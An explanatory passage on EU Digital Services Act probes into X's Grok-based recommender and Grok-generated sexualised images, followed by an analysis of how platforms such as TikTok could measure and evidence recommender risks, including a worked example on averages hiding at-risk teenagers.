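The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. In January 2026 it extended that inquiry to cover the risks of X's recommender systems, including the switch to a model based on Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission also opened a separate investigation into sexualised images that people had made with the Grok chatbot.

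X has already received one fine under the Act, of 120 million euros in December 2025. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives the reasons as deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers, so the fine was not a ruling on the recommender. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with EU rules (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). In early December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the Grok investigation as a test of whether the Commission would enforce the law. The Commission seems not to have made a decision on X's recommender by then.

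### What evidence a platform would need

TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows how an assessment can fail to measure the risk it rates. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok gives a whole category of "online engagement risks" a single rating of medium after safeguards. One safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that break up runs of similar videos, but TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates. It supports the rating partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules, although dispersion deals with videos that don't break them. It also measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by whether they change what people see.

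To gather better evidence, a platform would record what people see after they first watch a sensitive video. It would count how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, and whether people stay longer as a result. It would report these figures separately for minors and adults, and wouldn't rely on averages. Suppose 990 of 1,000 teenagers see two diet videos a day and the other ten see 80. If a measure halves the number for only the first group, the average falls by 36 percent, but the ten teenagers most at risk still see 80 a day.

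To show that a safeguard causes an improvement, the platform could first introduce it for a random share of users and compare them with the rest. It could test a "not interested" button by randomly giving people a weaker or stronger version, then counting how many of the next few hundred videos they are shown resemble the one they rejected. The platform also needs to check the classifier that labels sensitive videos against human judgement, because the videos it misses don't appear in the counts. For the February findings, relevant outcomes would include night-time use by minors and how often people open the app.

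Exposure is much easier to measure than harm. A platform can show within weeks that a change reduced long runs of diet videos, but it would need surveys or health data over a longer period to show that fewer people developed eating disorders.
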